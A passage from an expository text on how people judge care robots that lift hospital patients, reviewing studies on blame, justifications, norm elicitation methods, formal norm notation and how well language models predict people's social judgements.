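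Soares, Piçarra and colleagues (2023), in *Ethics 4.0*, adapted the story for 524 participants, mostly from Brazil and Portugal, and removed the use of force. The nurse either accepts the patient's refusal or doesn't. Again people found it more acceptable to respect the refusal. But the researchers emphasize differences in warmth and responsibility, both rated higher for the human than the robot, rather than differences in acceptance. Perhaps people object to a robot overruling a patient mainly when it uses force. This comparison can only suggest that, because the samples and stories also differ in other ways, and Soares and colleagues recruited through social networks and acquaintances.

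If people judge robots more harshly than humans for the same action, that matters for a robot whose job is to lift patients. Suppose a patient says "no, leave me" when she is already a few inches off the mattress. A nurse might finish the lift, reasoning that the chair is closer than a safe way back, and an onlooker might give the nurse the benefit of the doubt. The same onlooker would probably judge the robot more harshly. So even if nurses routinely finish the lift in such cases, designers shouldn't have the robot do the same without separately asking people what they would accept from a robot.

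### Where the blame goes

The mine story mentions only the agent and the miners, so participants have few candidates for blame, whereas a hospital has many. When Laakasuo and colleagues told the forced medication story to 30 residents of Finnish care homes, aged 69 to 97, two thirds held the doctor or the robot's programmer responsible. Many were unsure who was ultimately responsible but adamant that the robot wasn't. When asked to imagine a human nurse instead, about half held the nurse responsible.

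Intensive-care nurses expect to be blamed if they follow a machine's advice and a patient is harmed. In *Working With AI and Robotic Systems While Preserving Clinical Judgement*, one said that nurses would be at fault if they had followed an AI's recommendation without questioning it. Another pointed out that nurses question even doctors' orders, so they could hardly follow a machine's without checking them. The nurse with her hand near the stop button may therefore worry that she will be blamed if the lift goes wrong, a concern that onlookers cannot see.

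Other studies disagree about whether machines attract more blame than people. *The AI Double Standard* (2024) reviews research in which participants blamed AIs more than humans for accidents with self-driving cars and for failing to save lives in moral dilemmas. It also describes a study of 513 people in which participants blamed an AI less than the other agents when a decision caused harm. One possible reason for the conflict is that how much people blame a machine depends on who else is involved in the scenario. If a researcher asks only how much blame the robot deserves, participants who are angry about the accident can't assign blame to anyone else.

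Blame also depends on how people see an agent's social position. In *AI in the Sky*, Malle, Magar and Scheutz (2017) asked people to judge a human pilot or an AI ordered to launch a missile strike that could kill bystanders. As Sundvall and colleagues summarize the results, people blamed the pilot more for disobeying than for obeying. They blamed the AI equally for both, and less than the pilot for disobeying. Malle and colleagues found that people less readily see artificial agents as embedded in social structures, and so justify the agents' actions differently. An AI that refuses an order, for example, does not let down a commander as a pilot would.

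Hospitals also have a chain of command. If a doctor wants a patient in her chair by noon but the patient looks faint, a nurse who refuses to lift her has to face that doctor at the next ward round. People might see a robot's refusal as less of an affront. That would favour letting the robot decline unsafe lifts, although lifting a patient is very different from carrying out a missile strike.

Blame for one robot's actions sometimes spreads to other machines. *The AI Double Standard* is about moral spillover, in which one agent's conduct changes people's view of others like it, and its subtitle gives the result as "Humans Judge All AIs for the Actions of One". If a robot handles one patient roughly, the hospital may no longer want the machine that delivers clean sheets, although a rough lift by one nurse doesn't usually make a ward distrust other nurses.

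### Giving reasons

Explaining an action means saying why it happened, while justifying it means saying why it was right. If a robot lifting a patient stops with her in mid-air, the message "pressure limit exceeded in left arm" explains the stop. "I've stopped because her hand is near the rail" also justifies it, because the patient's daughter can see the hand and agree that it is a good reason to stop.

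Justifications may help. Komatsu and colleagues suggest that people blame a robot more than a human for not acting because they find the robot's decision harder to imagine and justify. If so, telling them the robot's reasons should reduce the difference in blame. The care-home residents interviewed by Laakasuo and colleagues were divided about whether forced medication would be worse from a human, who would know what she was doing. But many said that a human nurse could at least be asked for her reasons. A woman of 73 added that a nurse could go back to the doctor and find out what the order meant. The residents thought of the robot as a cold machine that nobody could negotiate with.

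The experiment by Soares and colleagues offers some indirect support. In some versions, the nurse tells the reluctant patient what she would gain by taking the medicine, and in others what she would lose by refusing it. Participants found nurses who didn't accept the refusal more trustworthy when they talked about gains. But this result concerns trust in a nurse who is trying to persuade a patient. It doesn't show that a robot can reduce blame by defending itself after something has gone wrong.

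A justification given to a bystander has to meet conditions that one given to the patient doesn't. It shouldn't reveal private information, since a second patient in the room can hear it too. "I'm holding her tightly because she gets confused and struggles" may be an excellent reason, but it tells a stranger about the woman's mental state. The robot could instead say "I'm holding her firmly so she doesn't slip", if that's true, and the nurse could tell the daughter the rest in the corridor, where she can ask questions. The robot also has to give its actual reason. If it says the woman's hand is near the rail every time it stops, the daughter will eventually notice that this is false when her mother's hands are in her lap.

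The listener must also accept the norm behind the robot's reason. Suppose the designers made the robot lift patients quickly so that one nurse could get 12 of them up before breakfast. "I lift quickly to keep the ward on schedule" would be honest, but it would probably make a patient's daughter angrier than silence. Rewording it would not help, because she objects to the reason itself. Writing out the robot's justifications during design is an easy way to find choices that nobody would want to defend at the bedside.

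### A rescue no person would attempt

*Feats without Heroes* (Scheutz and Arnold, 2016) considers robots that obey a human norm in ways no human would. In its example, a companion robot is taking its user shopping by subway. Its job is to remember what to buy and get the user home safely. Two minutes before the train is due, a frail stranger falls onto the track and can't get up, while other passengers shout from the platform. The robot jumps down, lifts the stranger to safety, and prepares to slide along the rail when the braking train hits it.

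People are ordinarily expected to save somebody's life if they can. We don't expect them to do it regardless of the harm to themselves, because they feel pain, fear death and have families who need them. Scheutz and Arnold argue that these limits come from facts about people, so the limits may not apply to a robot that differs in these ways. Such a robot might detach one of its own limbs to use as a tool, or go on working half-crushed under a car. This would be heroic in a person, or what philosophers call supererogatory, meaning more than morality demands, but it may simply be the best action available to the robot. Scheutz and Arnold are therefore wary of calling the robot a hero, and would rather ask whether its action was right and whether its reasoning can be checked.

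The argument can also make a robot's duties heavier. A bystander who stays on the platform has an excuse that the robot may lack. Courts often ask what a reasonable person would have done, but Scheutz and Arnold think an onlooker judging the robot would have to ask what she herself should have done with its abilities. This fits the finding that people blame robots more for doing nothing, although Scheutz and Arnold don't rely on that finding.

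A robot has no interests of its own to protect, but it shouldn't necessarily take every risk to itself, because people may be depending on it. A companion robot destroyed while trying to save a stranger on the track can't take its user home, and the user may be as frail as the stranger. A lifting robot that let go of its patient to catch her falling neighbour would only change which of them got hurt. Designers have to decide in advance how much weight to give to the people who depend on the robot.

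Scheutz and Arnold ask whether people around a robot could tell when it is just doing its job and when an important norm is at stake. Suppose the robot on the ward is parked by the wall when the second patient starts to roll out of bed. It lunges across the room and drops its padded arms to the floor so that she lands on them. Everybody would understand a nurse who did the same, because the nurse would look frightened and shout "she's falling!", but the daughter would see a heavy machine suddenly charge at a patient. It would help if the robot gave a short, loud warning and visibly returned to its place afterwards, since people also need to know when the emergency is over.

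Scheutz and Arnold also worry that extraordinary feats could produce awe or submission in the people whose help the robot needs. A nurse who has seen the robot catch a falling patient may stop watching for falls, or hesitate to press the stop button because she assumes the machine knows best. Other people might try to copy the robot. In the subway, they say, the robot may have to avoid being copied as well as make the rescue, because a passenger who follows it onto the track could die. On the ward, the danger is less dramatic but more likely. If the robot lifts patients with its arms straight out, a daughter who has watched it every day for a month may try the same at home and hurt her back.

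Scheutz and Arnold pose these as research questions, and their paper reports no experiments on whether people defer to robots or imitate them. It does show why a designer can't simply copy a nurse's norms into a robot. Many human norms rest on unstated assumptions about human bodies, such as that whoever is lifting will get tired and knows what pain feels like.

Another of their cases, less dramatic but more relevant to hospitals, involves an elder-care robot looking after a resident who is writhing in pain and asks for a painkiller a few hours early. The robot must not give medicine without the doctor's consent. The doctor has said that an early dose would do no harm, but was called away before authorizing it and won't return for two hours. The experiments give conflicting hints about how people would judge the robot. The mine results suggest that they would blame a robot that did nothing,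 but the Finnish results show only that they want a robot to respect a refusal, and this resident is asking for medicine. Researchers would have to ask people about this case to find out.

Designers should therefore treat a human norm as a hypothesis about robots and test it. Scheutz and Malle describe comparisons between human and robot agents in these terms, as a way to find where people's expectations of the two are the same and where they differ, so that designers know what requirements a robot must meet. But testing every rule on a ward would take years, so it matters how often human norms apply to robots unchanged.

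### The habit of treating machines as people

One school of thought says that people usually hold robots to the same norms as one another. In 1994 Clifford Nass and colleagues proposed that computers are social actors, meaning that people apply the same social rules to computers as to each other. People do this "mindlessly", out of habit, when a machine uses words, responds to them or does a job that a person used to do. When asked directly, the same people agree that a computer isn't human and that nobody should treat it as human.

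The early experiments were striking because they used plain desktop computers. In one from 1997, people did more work for a computer that had helped them. In another, they thought a computer with a female voice knew more about love and relationships, and one with a male voice was better at technical subjects. If people return favours to a desktop computer, they will surely expect manners from a robot that lifts their mother.

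But the habit of treating machines like people may wear off. Researchers who repeated early experiments some 30 years later found that people no longer treated desktop computers this way. One explanation is that people have since used computers enough to develop separate habits for them. Few people have experience with a lifting robot, so on its first day they may well expect of it what they expect of nurses. By the hundredth lift they may have expectations that apply only to the robot, which a hospital would miss if it tested reactions only in the first week.

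The dilemma experiments give mixed evidence on whether people hold robots to human norms. People blamed the human and the robot equally for switching the train or opening the chute, and they rated a robot nurse that respected a refusal about as highly as a human one. They disapproved of forced medication whether a human or a robot did it. A designer who assumed that human norms applied would have been about right in these cases, but wrong about the robots that did nothing, used force or rescued the guilty. Those are mostly cases where the agent does something people already find objectionable. Human norms therefore seem to be a fair guide to what people want from a robot, but a poor guide to how severely they will react if they don't get it.

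The two bodies of research also measure different things. Nass and his colleagues studied what people do without thinking, while participants in the mine experiments had time to read a story, consider it and type out their reasons. Both sets of findings could be true of the same person. When the robot's arms move too fast, the daughter may snap "careful!" at it as she would at a nurse, and an hour later write a letter of complaint addressed to the hospital. Designers should pay more attention to her first reaction if they care about the mood in the room, and to the letter if they care about whether the hospital keeps the robot.

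A team with limited time could begin by asking what each rule is for. "Draw the curtain first" will probably apply to the robot too, since the patient is just as exposed whoever lifts her. "Once you've started a lift, finish it" is much more worth testing. Nurses have this rule partly because their arms get tired, and partly because people trust that a nurse who carries on has looked at the patient's face and decided it's all right.

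## Finding out the norms before deployment

Norm elicitation is any method for finding out which norms people apply to a situation. Finding out whether "once you've started a lift, finish it" applies to a robot, for example, requires asking people or watching them. The cheapest methods describe a robot in words, and the most expensive have it lift a real patient while researchers observe the people present. Designers most need the answers while they are still designing the robot's arms, when they can use only the cheap methods.

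### Written cases

In a written case, a team describes what a robot does and asks people what they think of it. Their answers measure opinions about the description. The team can cover dozens of situations this way without building anything.

For *Perceptions of Domestic Robots' Normative Behavior Across Cultures*, Li, Milani and colleagues paid people in the United States and China a dollar each to take a 15-minute survey of this kind. It had 15 scenarios in which a household robot had to choose between norms, with 39 options in all. Participants rated each option from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree). The researchers kept answers from 301 American and 435 Chinese participants, after removing people who didn't finish, clicked through too fast or failed an attention check. The table gives average ratings for some of the options.

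| Scenario | What the robot should do | US | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Somebody walks towards it on the wrong side of a hallway | Keep to the right, as the rule says | 2.65 | 3.34 |
| | Move over to accommodate the person | 5.61 | 4.64 |
| Somebody asks its opinion of an outfit | Answer honestly | 5.40 | 4.69 |
| | Answer tactfully | 3.94 | 5.14 |
| An emergency starts while its owner is in the bathroom | Barge in | 5.35 | 4.56 |
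| | Knock first | 4.32 | 4.79 |
| A dinner guest may be allergic to the food | Interrupt and tell everyone | 4.49 | 3.56 |
| | Do nothing | 1.66 | 4.21 |

Li and colleagues also varied the details at random. In the allergy scenario, either the owner or the robot served the dish, the guests were friends or family, and the allergy was slight or severe, which made eight versions. Comparing the responses of people who read different versions shows which details matter. For example, participants were more willing to let the robot barge into the bathroom for a fire than for a burst pipe. A hospital could vary the lift scenario in the same way, with the curtain open or closed, the nurse near or far, and the patient's consent given just now or ten minutes ago.

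By far the largest difference in the table is over doing nothing about the allergy. Li and colleagues suggest that food allergies are less common in Asia and that people there take them less seriously. If so, both groups may agree that one should warn a guest who is in danger, and disagree only about how dangerous the allergy is. Similarly, visitors on a ward might object to a lift without a second nurse only because they think such machines often drop people. A survey can check for this by also asking how risky people think the action is. The Chinese participants were also about ten years younger on average, and more of them were women, so nationality may not explain every difference.

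Another team of researchers tried to turn survey answers into rules that a robot could follow. They took the role of developers of a care robot whose patient, Annie, refuses her medicine, and looked for behaviour that nearly everybody would accept. Their respondents, Americans recruited through the task website Amazon Mechanical Turk, considered 12 things the robot might do. Six concerned Annie's privacy and ranged from taking no action to texting people on a list she couldn't change. The other six concerned her autonomy and ranged from accepting her decision to shutting off the television, blocking the doorway, or holding her down and giving her the medicine by force. Respondents picked every action they thought permissible in eight versions of the story, in which going without the medicine would cause anything from slightly impaired vision to acute schizophrenia. The researchers kept the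 responses of 223 of the 304 people who finished.

Respondents also ranked each set of actions by how badly it violated privacy or autonomy. Kendall's W, a measure that runs from 0 for no agreement to 1 for complete agreement, was 0.64 for autonomy and only 0.37 for privacy. But in about half of the 96 combinations of action and illness, more than 75 per cent of people agreed on whether the action was permissible. The researchers drew five rules from the answers:

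1. The robot should always repeat its request that the patient take the medicine.
2. It should never restrain her.
3. If going without the medicine would cause acute schizophrenia, it should always do something about the refusal.
4. If the illness is severe, it should record her decision and tell her doctor or a person she trusts.
5. If the illness is less severe, it should never restrict her autonomy.

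The rule against restraint has the strongest support, because respondents rejected restraint for all eight illnesses, and the Finnish experiments on forced medication also support it. The other rules have weaker support. An objection from a quarter of people is far from near-unanimity, and on a ward of 24 patients it could mean six people. Few respondents worked in health care, and their median age was 34, so most were unlike both Annie and her nurse. The researchers suspect that people disagreed partly because they imagined different robots, and they expect more agreement about a real robot in a particular place. That is plausible, but they didn't test it.

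Both surveys measured what people themselves approved of, but a norm in Bicchieri's sense depends on what people expect of one another. The economists Erin Krupka and Roberto Weber devised a way to measure these expectations. They have people rate how socially appropriate an action is and pay them if their rating matches the most common one, which gives them a reason to report the norm rather than their own opinion.

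*Do people expect different behavior from large language models* (2026) applied their approach to the dictator game, in which one player divides some money and the other has no say. Participants judged the same division most appropriate whether a person or a language model made it, but rated the model's choices as less appropriate overall. This fits the pattern in the mine and nursing experiments. On a ward, researchers could ask a nurse what most of her colleagues would say about the robot's lift, and then what she thinks herself.

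### Letting people name the norms

A survey can test only the norms its designers have thought of. In *A General Methodology for Teaching Norms to Social Robots*, Malle, Rosen and colleagues (RO-MAN, 2020) started by having people supply the norms.

In one experiment, 80 people looked at pictures of places such as a library, a beach and a restaurant. Each person saw four of the eight places and had up to a minute per picture to type what one is "supposed to do here" or, in the other half of the experiment, "not allowed to do here". People listed an average of 3.7 to 7.4 norms per place, with fewer prohibitions than prescriptions. Prescriptions were also much more specific to a place. Of the 80 prescriptions in the top-ten lists for the eight places, 70 appeared on only one list, compared with 37 of the 80 prohibitions.

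Another 100 people saw a picture of a place and a list of 14 actions, and said whether each action was prescribed (or prohibited) there. Seven of the actions came from the earlier answers for that place and seven from other places. More than 90 per cent recognised the prescriptions that belonged to the place, including ones that few people had typed unprompted. But people also accepted about half of the prescriptions from other places.

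When people type freely, they leave out norms that they would recognise at once, as one would expect if Bicchieri is right that people follow norms without reflection, but when they choose from a list, they may agree to almost anything reasonable. A ward team could use free answers to find candidate norms, then list them with some decoys from other wards. If nurses accept the decoys as readily as the candidates, the team learns little from the list.

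Malle and colleagues call the resulting collection a starting norm base, and they would add to it from training materials, hospital manuals and interviews. The robot's software then plays a "norm-learning game". A person tells it, for example, that it is at the front desk and has to take Ms Jones her medicine. The software proposes a series of actions, and the person corrects it if it has mistaken the situation, missed a norm, or given a norm the wrong importance, perhaps by proposing to walk through an open door before announcing itself. The game starts in text, moves to virtual reality, and ends with a physical robot. Malle and colleagues had run the two experiments on people but had not yet fully tested the rest. They also asked participants what "one" should do in a place, so the norms they collected are for people, and a team would still have to check whether they apply to robots.

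### Films, headsets, hidden operators and trials

A film shows speed, distance and faces, which readers of a written case have to imagine. *RobotEQ-Video* (Che, Lian and colleagues, 2026) tested how well people judged whether a robot's action was proper when they had only a line of text, when they also saw a single frame, and when they watched the whole clip. Their answers were closer to the agreed judgement with a frame than with text alone, and closest with the clip. So even when a written survey seems to settle a norm, people may judge the action differently once they see the scene.

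A team can film a robot doing the lift once, or make a good animation, and show the result to thousands of people. What viewers notice depends on what the camera shows. The clips in RobotEQ-Video mostly last six to ten seconds and show the scene from the robot's viewpoint, which is useful for training a robot but leaves the robot out of the picture. A hospital should film the whole lift from the second bed and from the chair by the window, though viewers will still be watching a stranger from a safe place.

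In virtual reality, a person wearing a headset can lie in the second bed and turn her head as the robot's life-sized arms come past the curtain. The team can measure how close and how fast feels wrong, which is hard to judge from a flat film. They can also test things that nobody should do to a patient, such as a lift that jolts or stops halfway. They have to build the room and the robot in software and run participants through the simulation one at a time. The main weakness is that nothing is physically there, so a participant playing the patient feels no arms under her back, and one playing the neighbour knows that nobody can fall. Some of the people whose views matter most, such as confused or very frail patients, may be unable to use a headset.

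In a Wizard of Oz study, a hidden person steers a real robot while people believe it acts by itself. The white box that asked for help on the Sydney campus was steered this way. Researchers can observe what people do, including things they would never mention in a survey, such as reaching for the patient's hand. They need a robot body and a skilled operator, and they must explain the deception to participants afterwards. To study a robot lifting a patient, it would be safer to have a healthy volunteer play the patient, tell her who is steering, and deceive only the onlookers.

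Tests with a hidden operator can make a robot look too good, because the operator uses her own social sense. If she sees a patient frown and slows the robot down, onlookers credit the robot. *Using Vision-Language Models as Proxies for Social Intelligence in Human-Robot Interaction* (2025) gives some idea of how well software does this work. An expert operator checked an AI model's readings of people near a robot. The model handled 14 of 17 cases correctly when it only had to consider where people were standing, but it described only 65 of 108 clips correctly when it had to interpret their gaze. A team that used a hidden operator should therefore repeat the test with the robot's own software before trusting the result.

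A supervised trial comes closest to real use. The robot lifts patients who have agreed to it, on the ward, with a nurse at the stop button. Researchers can see how a neighbouring patient reacts to the tenth lift as well as the first, and whether nurses start leaving the robot in the store room. But a trial needs a finished, safety-tested machine, so it comes after the design choices that are hardest to change. Patients who dislike the idea will decline to take part, and the nurse's attention may make the lift look more like help than it will when she is busy.

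Trials are also short, so they can miss uncommon objections. If nobody objects in 100 lifts, the true rate of objections could still be as high as about 3 per cent, by a standard rule of thumb (three divided by the number of lifts). At RIKEN's figure of 40 lifts a day, that would be more than one objection a day.

### Writing a norm down

Whatever the method, engineers need the results in a form that a program can use. In *Feats without Heroes*, Scheutz and Arnold write a norm like this:

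C → (¬) {O, P} {α, σ}

C is a context, and the arrow means "implies". O means "obligatory" and P means "permitted". A norm can be about an action (α) or a state of affairs (σ). The sign ¬ means "not" and is optional. Each norm takes one item from each pair of braces, so there are eight kinds of norm.

¬P(α) means that the robot must not do α, while ¬O(α) means only that it needn't. Ordinary survey questions can easily fail to distinguish the two. Someone who disagrees that "the robot should tell the daughter before lifting" may think that telling her is unnecessary or that it would breach the patient's privacy, and engineers would have to program the robot differently in each case.

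Three norms for the lift could look like this:

1. The patient is about to be lifted and others can see her → O(the curtain is closed).
2. The patient says "stop" → ¬P(moving her).
3. The patient is off the bed and looks faint → O(she is resting on the bed or in the chair).

The curtain norm requires a state, so it doesn't matter whether the nurse or the robot closes the curtain. The "stop" norm forbids an action. Suppose the patient is in mid-air, turns pale and says "stop". The robot can't satisfy both norms 2 and 3, because norm 3 requires it to get her onto something solid, which it can do only by moving her, and norm 2 forbids moving her.

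Scheutz and Arnold suggest two ways to handle conflicting norms. Engineers can nest the contexts, so that "she says 'stop' and looks faint" has its own norm, perhaps that the robot may lower her by the shortest route. Or they can give the norms weights. Malle and colleagues develop the second idea by giving every norm a force between −1, for the strictest prohibition, and +1, for the strictest requirement. The robot then picks the action whose norm violations are least serious in total. If people gave "don't move her after she says 'stop'" a force of −0.8 and "get a fainting patient onto a surface" +0.9, the robot would lower her.

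Those two figures are invented, but they show the risk of weighting. What happens to the patient depends on a difference of 0.1, which slightly different survey wording could easily reverse. Nesting takes more work because somebody has to think of the combination beforehand, but nurses and patients can then discuss that exact case. For a conflict this foreseeable, the extra work seems worth it.

Malle and colleagues also record which community a norm belongs to and how widely people follow it, neither of which appears in Scheutz and Arnold's formula. If the community isn't recorded, an engineer who finds "C → P(lift)" in the software can't tell whether patients agreed to it or only staff did.

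### One total, four different hospitals

Suppose a hospital asks 60 staff, 60 patients and 60 visitors whether the robot may lift a patient without asking her again if she consented ten minutes earlier. All the numbers are invented. In hospital A, 48 staff, 33 patients and 24 visitors say yes. That is 105 of 180, or 58 per cent, which a manager reading quickly might take as modest support. The other three hospitals in the table have the same total.

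| Hospital | Staff who say yes | Patients who say yes | Visitors who say yes | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 48 (80%) | 33 (55%) | 24 (40%) | 58% |
| B | 35 (58%) | 35 (58%) | 35 (58%) | 58% |
| C | 54 (90%) | 12 (20%) | 39 (65%) | 58% |
| D | 18 (30%) | 54 (90%) | 33 (55%) | 58% |

In hospital A, support is lower among people less involved in the work. Staff know that ten minutes is a short time on a ward, while a visitor may see only a robot that lifts somebody without speaking. The simplest remedy is for the robot to say "You agreed to get up. Ready now?" and wait for a nod. This takes a few seconds, addresses the visitors' likely objection, and also suits the 27 patients who said no. The designer should then ask a new sample about the changed lift, since the visitors may have objected for another reason.

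In hospital B, knowing a person's role doesn't help the designer predict their answer. People may have read the question differently, with some imagining a patient who has fallen asleep since she agreed. The designer could ask separately about a patient who has stayed awake and one who has slept. If people are still evenly divided, each patient could choose in advance whether the robot should ask again.

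The answer for Hospital C is clear despite its total. The robot should ask again, even if staff find the old consent convenient, because four out of five patients object to its relying on that consent and patients are the people it lifts.

Hospital D is the hardest to interpret. Most staff are unhappy even though patients are happy, perhaps because nurses have seen how quickly a patient can become dizzy or confused. If that is the reason, the robot needs to check the patient's condition, and asking her again would be only part of that check. If staff are instead afraid of being blamed for an accident, changing the robot won't help, and the hospital has to decide who is responsible.

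The total also depends on who answered. If hospital A had asked 100 staff, 40 patients and 40 visitors, and opinions within each group had stayed the same, the total would have risen to 66 per cent. Small gaps between groups can also be due to chance. With 60 people in each group, the difference between A's staff and patients is too large to put down to chance, but a gap like the one between its patients and visitors would turn up by chance about one time in ten. Percentages can't determine how much say each group should have.

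### Asking a model instead

A language model, such as the one behind a chatbot, is a program trained on huge amounts of text. A vision-language model also takes in pictures or video. If such a model could predict how people judge a robot, designers could test a thousand versions of a lift overnight.

In an early test, Wachowiak, Coles and colleagues (2024) gave models the questions from three previous studies and reported the results in *Are Large Language Models Aligned with People's Social Intuitions for Human-Robot Interactions?* GPT-4's answers correlated strongly with people's answers about how a robot should communicate, for instance after an error (0.82, where 1 is a perfect correlation), and about how desirable, intentional or surprising a behaviour was (0.83). But no model predicted well when people judge a robot differently from a human, and a designer who already knows the ward's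 norms for humans most needs to learn these differences. The models also tended to rate behaviour as more desirable than people did.

Those models are now old, and newer ones have been tested on video. Che and colleagues showed 48 models more than 2,000 clips and asked whether particular actions by a robot would be proper. The best model, GPT-5.6-Luna, scored 79.5 on an average of several measures of agreement, compared with 86.9 for people. In the computer-generated clips, it approved 74 per cent of the actions that people considered proper and rejected 85 per cent of those they considered improper. A robot that relied on it would often hold back when people wanted help, and would still do about one in seven of the things they objected to. *RobotEQ* (2026), the forerunner of this test, used still images and also found that models did worse than people.

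These scores probably overstate the models' ability. Eight Chinese students familiar with robots supplied the human judgements, four for each clip, and Che and colleagues dropped the actions on which the students disagreed too much. That makes sense for a test with right answers, but designers want help with the contested cases, since they can usually guess what everybody agrees on.

*SocialNav-SUB* (Munje, Tang and colleagues, 2025) keeps people's disagreements in its scoring. The study collected answers from people and models to 4,968 questions about 60 scenes of a robot moving through crowds, with at least five people answering about each scene. The basic measure, probability of agreement, is the share of people who gave the same answer as the model. If three of five people answer that a pedestrian is making way for the robot, a model that gives the same answer scores 0.6. A second measure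 divides this by the share who gave the most common answer, so the model scores 0.6 ÷ 0.6 = 1. The other two people's answer would score 0.4 ÷ 0.6, or 0.67, and a wrong answer to a question on which everyone agrees would score 0. The best model scored lower than both simple hand-written rules and the most common human answer.

The second measure is fair to a model, since a model can't agree with both sides. But it is awkward for a hospital, because in hospital A a model that answered "yes" would score a perfect 1 while contradicting 60 per cent of the visitors.

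Predicting individual preferences is harder. In *RobotEQ 3.0* (Zhang, Che and colleagues, 2026), ten people looked at 1,800 scenes, each with five socially reasonable robot actions, and picked the ones they preferred, an average of 2.24 per scene. One model, Qwen3.5-27B-Instruct, scored 64.1 out of 100 at predicting their choices. When the researchers also gave it information about each person, such as personality and trust in robots, it scored 73.9. This gain is a best case, because the researchers reported whichever selection of information worked best for each person and had chosen ten people who were unlike one another. Still, it suggests that a short questionnaire on admission might help a robot guess whether a patient likes to chat during a lift, though the robot could also ask her.

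The most worrying failure is in judging people's feelings. In *When Robots Rate Their Own Interactions*, Lockwood, Mahmud and colleagues (2026) gave five models transcripts of conversations between 25 older adults and a robot. The models estimated fairly well how much each person had enjoyed the conversation (correlations of 0.46 to 0.72). But all five tended to rate the people who had found talking to the robot strangest as the most comfortable (correlations of −0.44 to −0.67). Lockwood and colleagues think the models mistook engagement for comfort. A patient who talks a lot while the robot's arms slide under her may be enjoying herself or nervous, and a model could pick the wrong one every time. Engineers could reverse such a score, but only after real patients had told them it was wrong.

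Some of the failures may come from misjudging norms rather than misreading the scene. *EgoNormia* (Rezaei, Fu and colleagues, 2025) tested models on videos of human activity, asking them to choose the most appropriate next action and the reason for it. The best model got both right 53.7 per cent of the time, compared with 92.4 per cent for people. More than 70 per cent of the errors came from reasoning about norms, and fewer than 25 per cent from misreading the scene. Models have improved since then, and they do well on easier tasks. *MM-SCALE* (2026) found that six models ranked the moral acceptability of actions in pictures much as people did, though it treats this as a preliminary check before harder tests.

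Models may be more useful for improving the questions than for answering them. *UnexpectedParrots* (2026) describes a tool that creates 50 simulated respondents with different biographies, gives them a draft study, and lets the researcher read their reasoning to see whether they understood the question the same way. For the question about consent, some might take "consent" to mean a signed form and others a nod. The hospital could then fix the wording before asking 180 people. If the simulation is wrong, the hospital loses a few minutes, whereas a wrong prediction of people's answers could be built into the robot's behavior.

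### When nobody can list the robot's actions

So far, the designers have known what the robot will do. They chose its grip, speed and words, so they could ask people about each. A robot can also run on a general model that takes camera images and an instruction such as "help her into the chair" and produces the movements. It may lift her differently each time, depending on how she lies and where the chair stands. Designers can't list all of this robot's actions in a survey, because they don't know in advance what they will be.

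When a model chooses how a robot lifts a patient, norms about states are more useful than norms about actions. "Move the left arm under her knees at this speed" is of little use if the model may choose another way to lift her. "She is covered", "her head is supported" and "she can see the nurse" apply however the robot moves. So a team should ask people which states must hold throughout any lift, and which few actions are never permitted. The engineers can enforce some of these norms outside the model. For example, a limit on the motors works even if the model commands a higher speed.

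The team can also have the model perform several hundred lifts in simulation first and then ask people to judge them. This resembles Malle and colleagues' game, in which the robot proposes actions and people correct them, except that their early version limits the robot to a fixed set of actions. People won't watch hundreds of lifts, so another model could pick out the doubtful ones for them. Judging by the RobotEQ-Video results, it would miss some, so people should also see a random sample of the rest.

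A second model could also check each movement just before the robot makes it, though this helps less if both models miss the same problems. Weiner and Korpan (2026), in *Evaluating Social Reasoning in Embodied Vision-Language Models*, warn that when several robots rely on one model, its social mistakes can affect many decisions at once. They tested Gemini Robotics-ER, a model specialised for robots, on recordings of people with real robots. It was better than the general model GPT-4o-mini at noticing a robot's errors and competence, but worse at detailed social judgements. The two models come from different companies, so specialisation may not explain the difference. Either way, a model that is good at controlling a robot's arms isn't necessarily good at noticing when a patient objects to what the robot is doing.

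Researchers disagree about whether engineers can program social norms into a robot or whether it has to learn them from people, as *Toward understanding the effects of socially aware robot behavior* reports. Li and colleagues favour a robot that reasons about norms, because their participants' answers changed so much with the details. For lifting a patient, a mixture seems safer. Engineers could program the few seconds when the robot's arms hold the patient's weight, so that people can judge exactly that movement beforehand, and let the general model handle the approach, the talking and the wheelchair.

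When a general model's maker updates it, the robot's movements can also change. A ward may approve a way of lifting patients in March and get a slightly different one in June, from a robot that looks the same. The hospital would have to show people the new lifts and get their reactions again, which it can do only if someone tells it about the update.

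## Why engineers are said to need norm experts

A survey about the robot's lift will mention the curtain only if somebody on the team has thought of it, and many researchers conclude that engineers shouldn't do this work alone. Dana, Andrews and colleagues (2023), in *Socially Cognizant Robotics for a Technology Enhanced Society*, for example, want to bring in social scientists because they have methods that robotics usually lacks. Step by step, the argument for norm experts is:

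1. Whether a robot's action is acceptable depends on norms specific to the setting.
2. Many of these norms are tacit, meaning that people follow them without being able to state them.
3. Engineers' own intuitions are an unreliable guide to them.
4. People who study the norms, or live by them, are a better guide.
5. Therefore the design of robots needs such people.

### How well the argument holds up

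Local norms matter a great deal for some of the robot's behaviour but hardly at all for the rest. How long it should wait for an answer, or where a visitor may stand, probably differs from one ward to the next, but engineers don't need to study a ward to know that the robot mustn't drop people. Premise 1 is also easier to defend as a claim about acceptance than about acceptability, because a ward can have a bad norm.

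The tacit part of a norm is often its timing and its exceptions, which a programmer has to specify. *From Pluralistic Normative Principles to Autonomous-Agent Rules* (Townsend, Paterson and colleagues, 2022) lists closing the curtains, asking permission and checking the temperature among the things a human carer naturally considers when dressing somebody. Most nurses could probably tell an engineer about all three, so closing the curtains is a poor example of a tacit norm. They would find it harder to say how many seconds they wait before taking a patient's silence for a yes.

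Engineers have visited hospitals and some have been patients, so their intuitions have some value. The problem is that they check those intuitions with their colleagues. A developer interviewed in *What Norms Are Social Robots Reflecting?* (Tanqueray and Larsson, 2023) said that she learned a robot's limits by spending time with it, looked for a solution, and then tried the solution out on her colleagues. People who work in a robotics laboratory are used to robots, and few of them are in the vulnerable position of a hospital patient when they test one.

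Premise 4 covers both people who live by a norm and people who study it, and premise 2 counts against the first group. If a norm is tacit, the nurse who lives by it may be unable to state it. A sociologist can state what she has observed, but she may have been on the ward for only two weeks. Insiders can also be wrong about what their peers think. The landlords in the 1972 study, all insiders, badly misjudged one another.

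Both groups also know mainly about people. A nurse with 30 years' experience can say how her colleagues would judge a nurse who lifted a patient without speaking. She has probably never watched them judge a robot, and the Finnish experiments on forced medication suggest that they might judge it more harshly.

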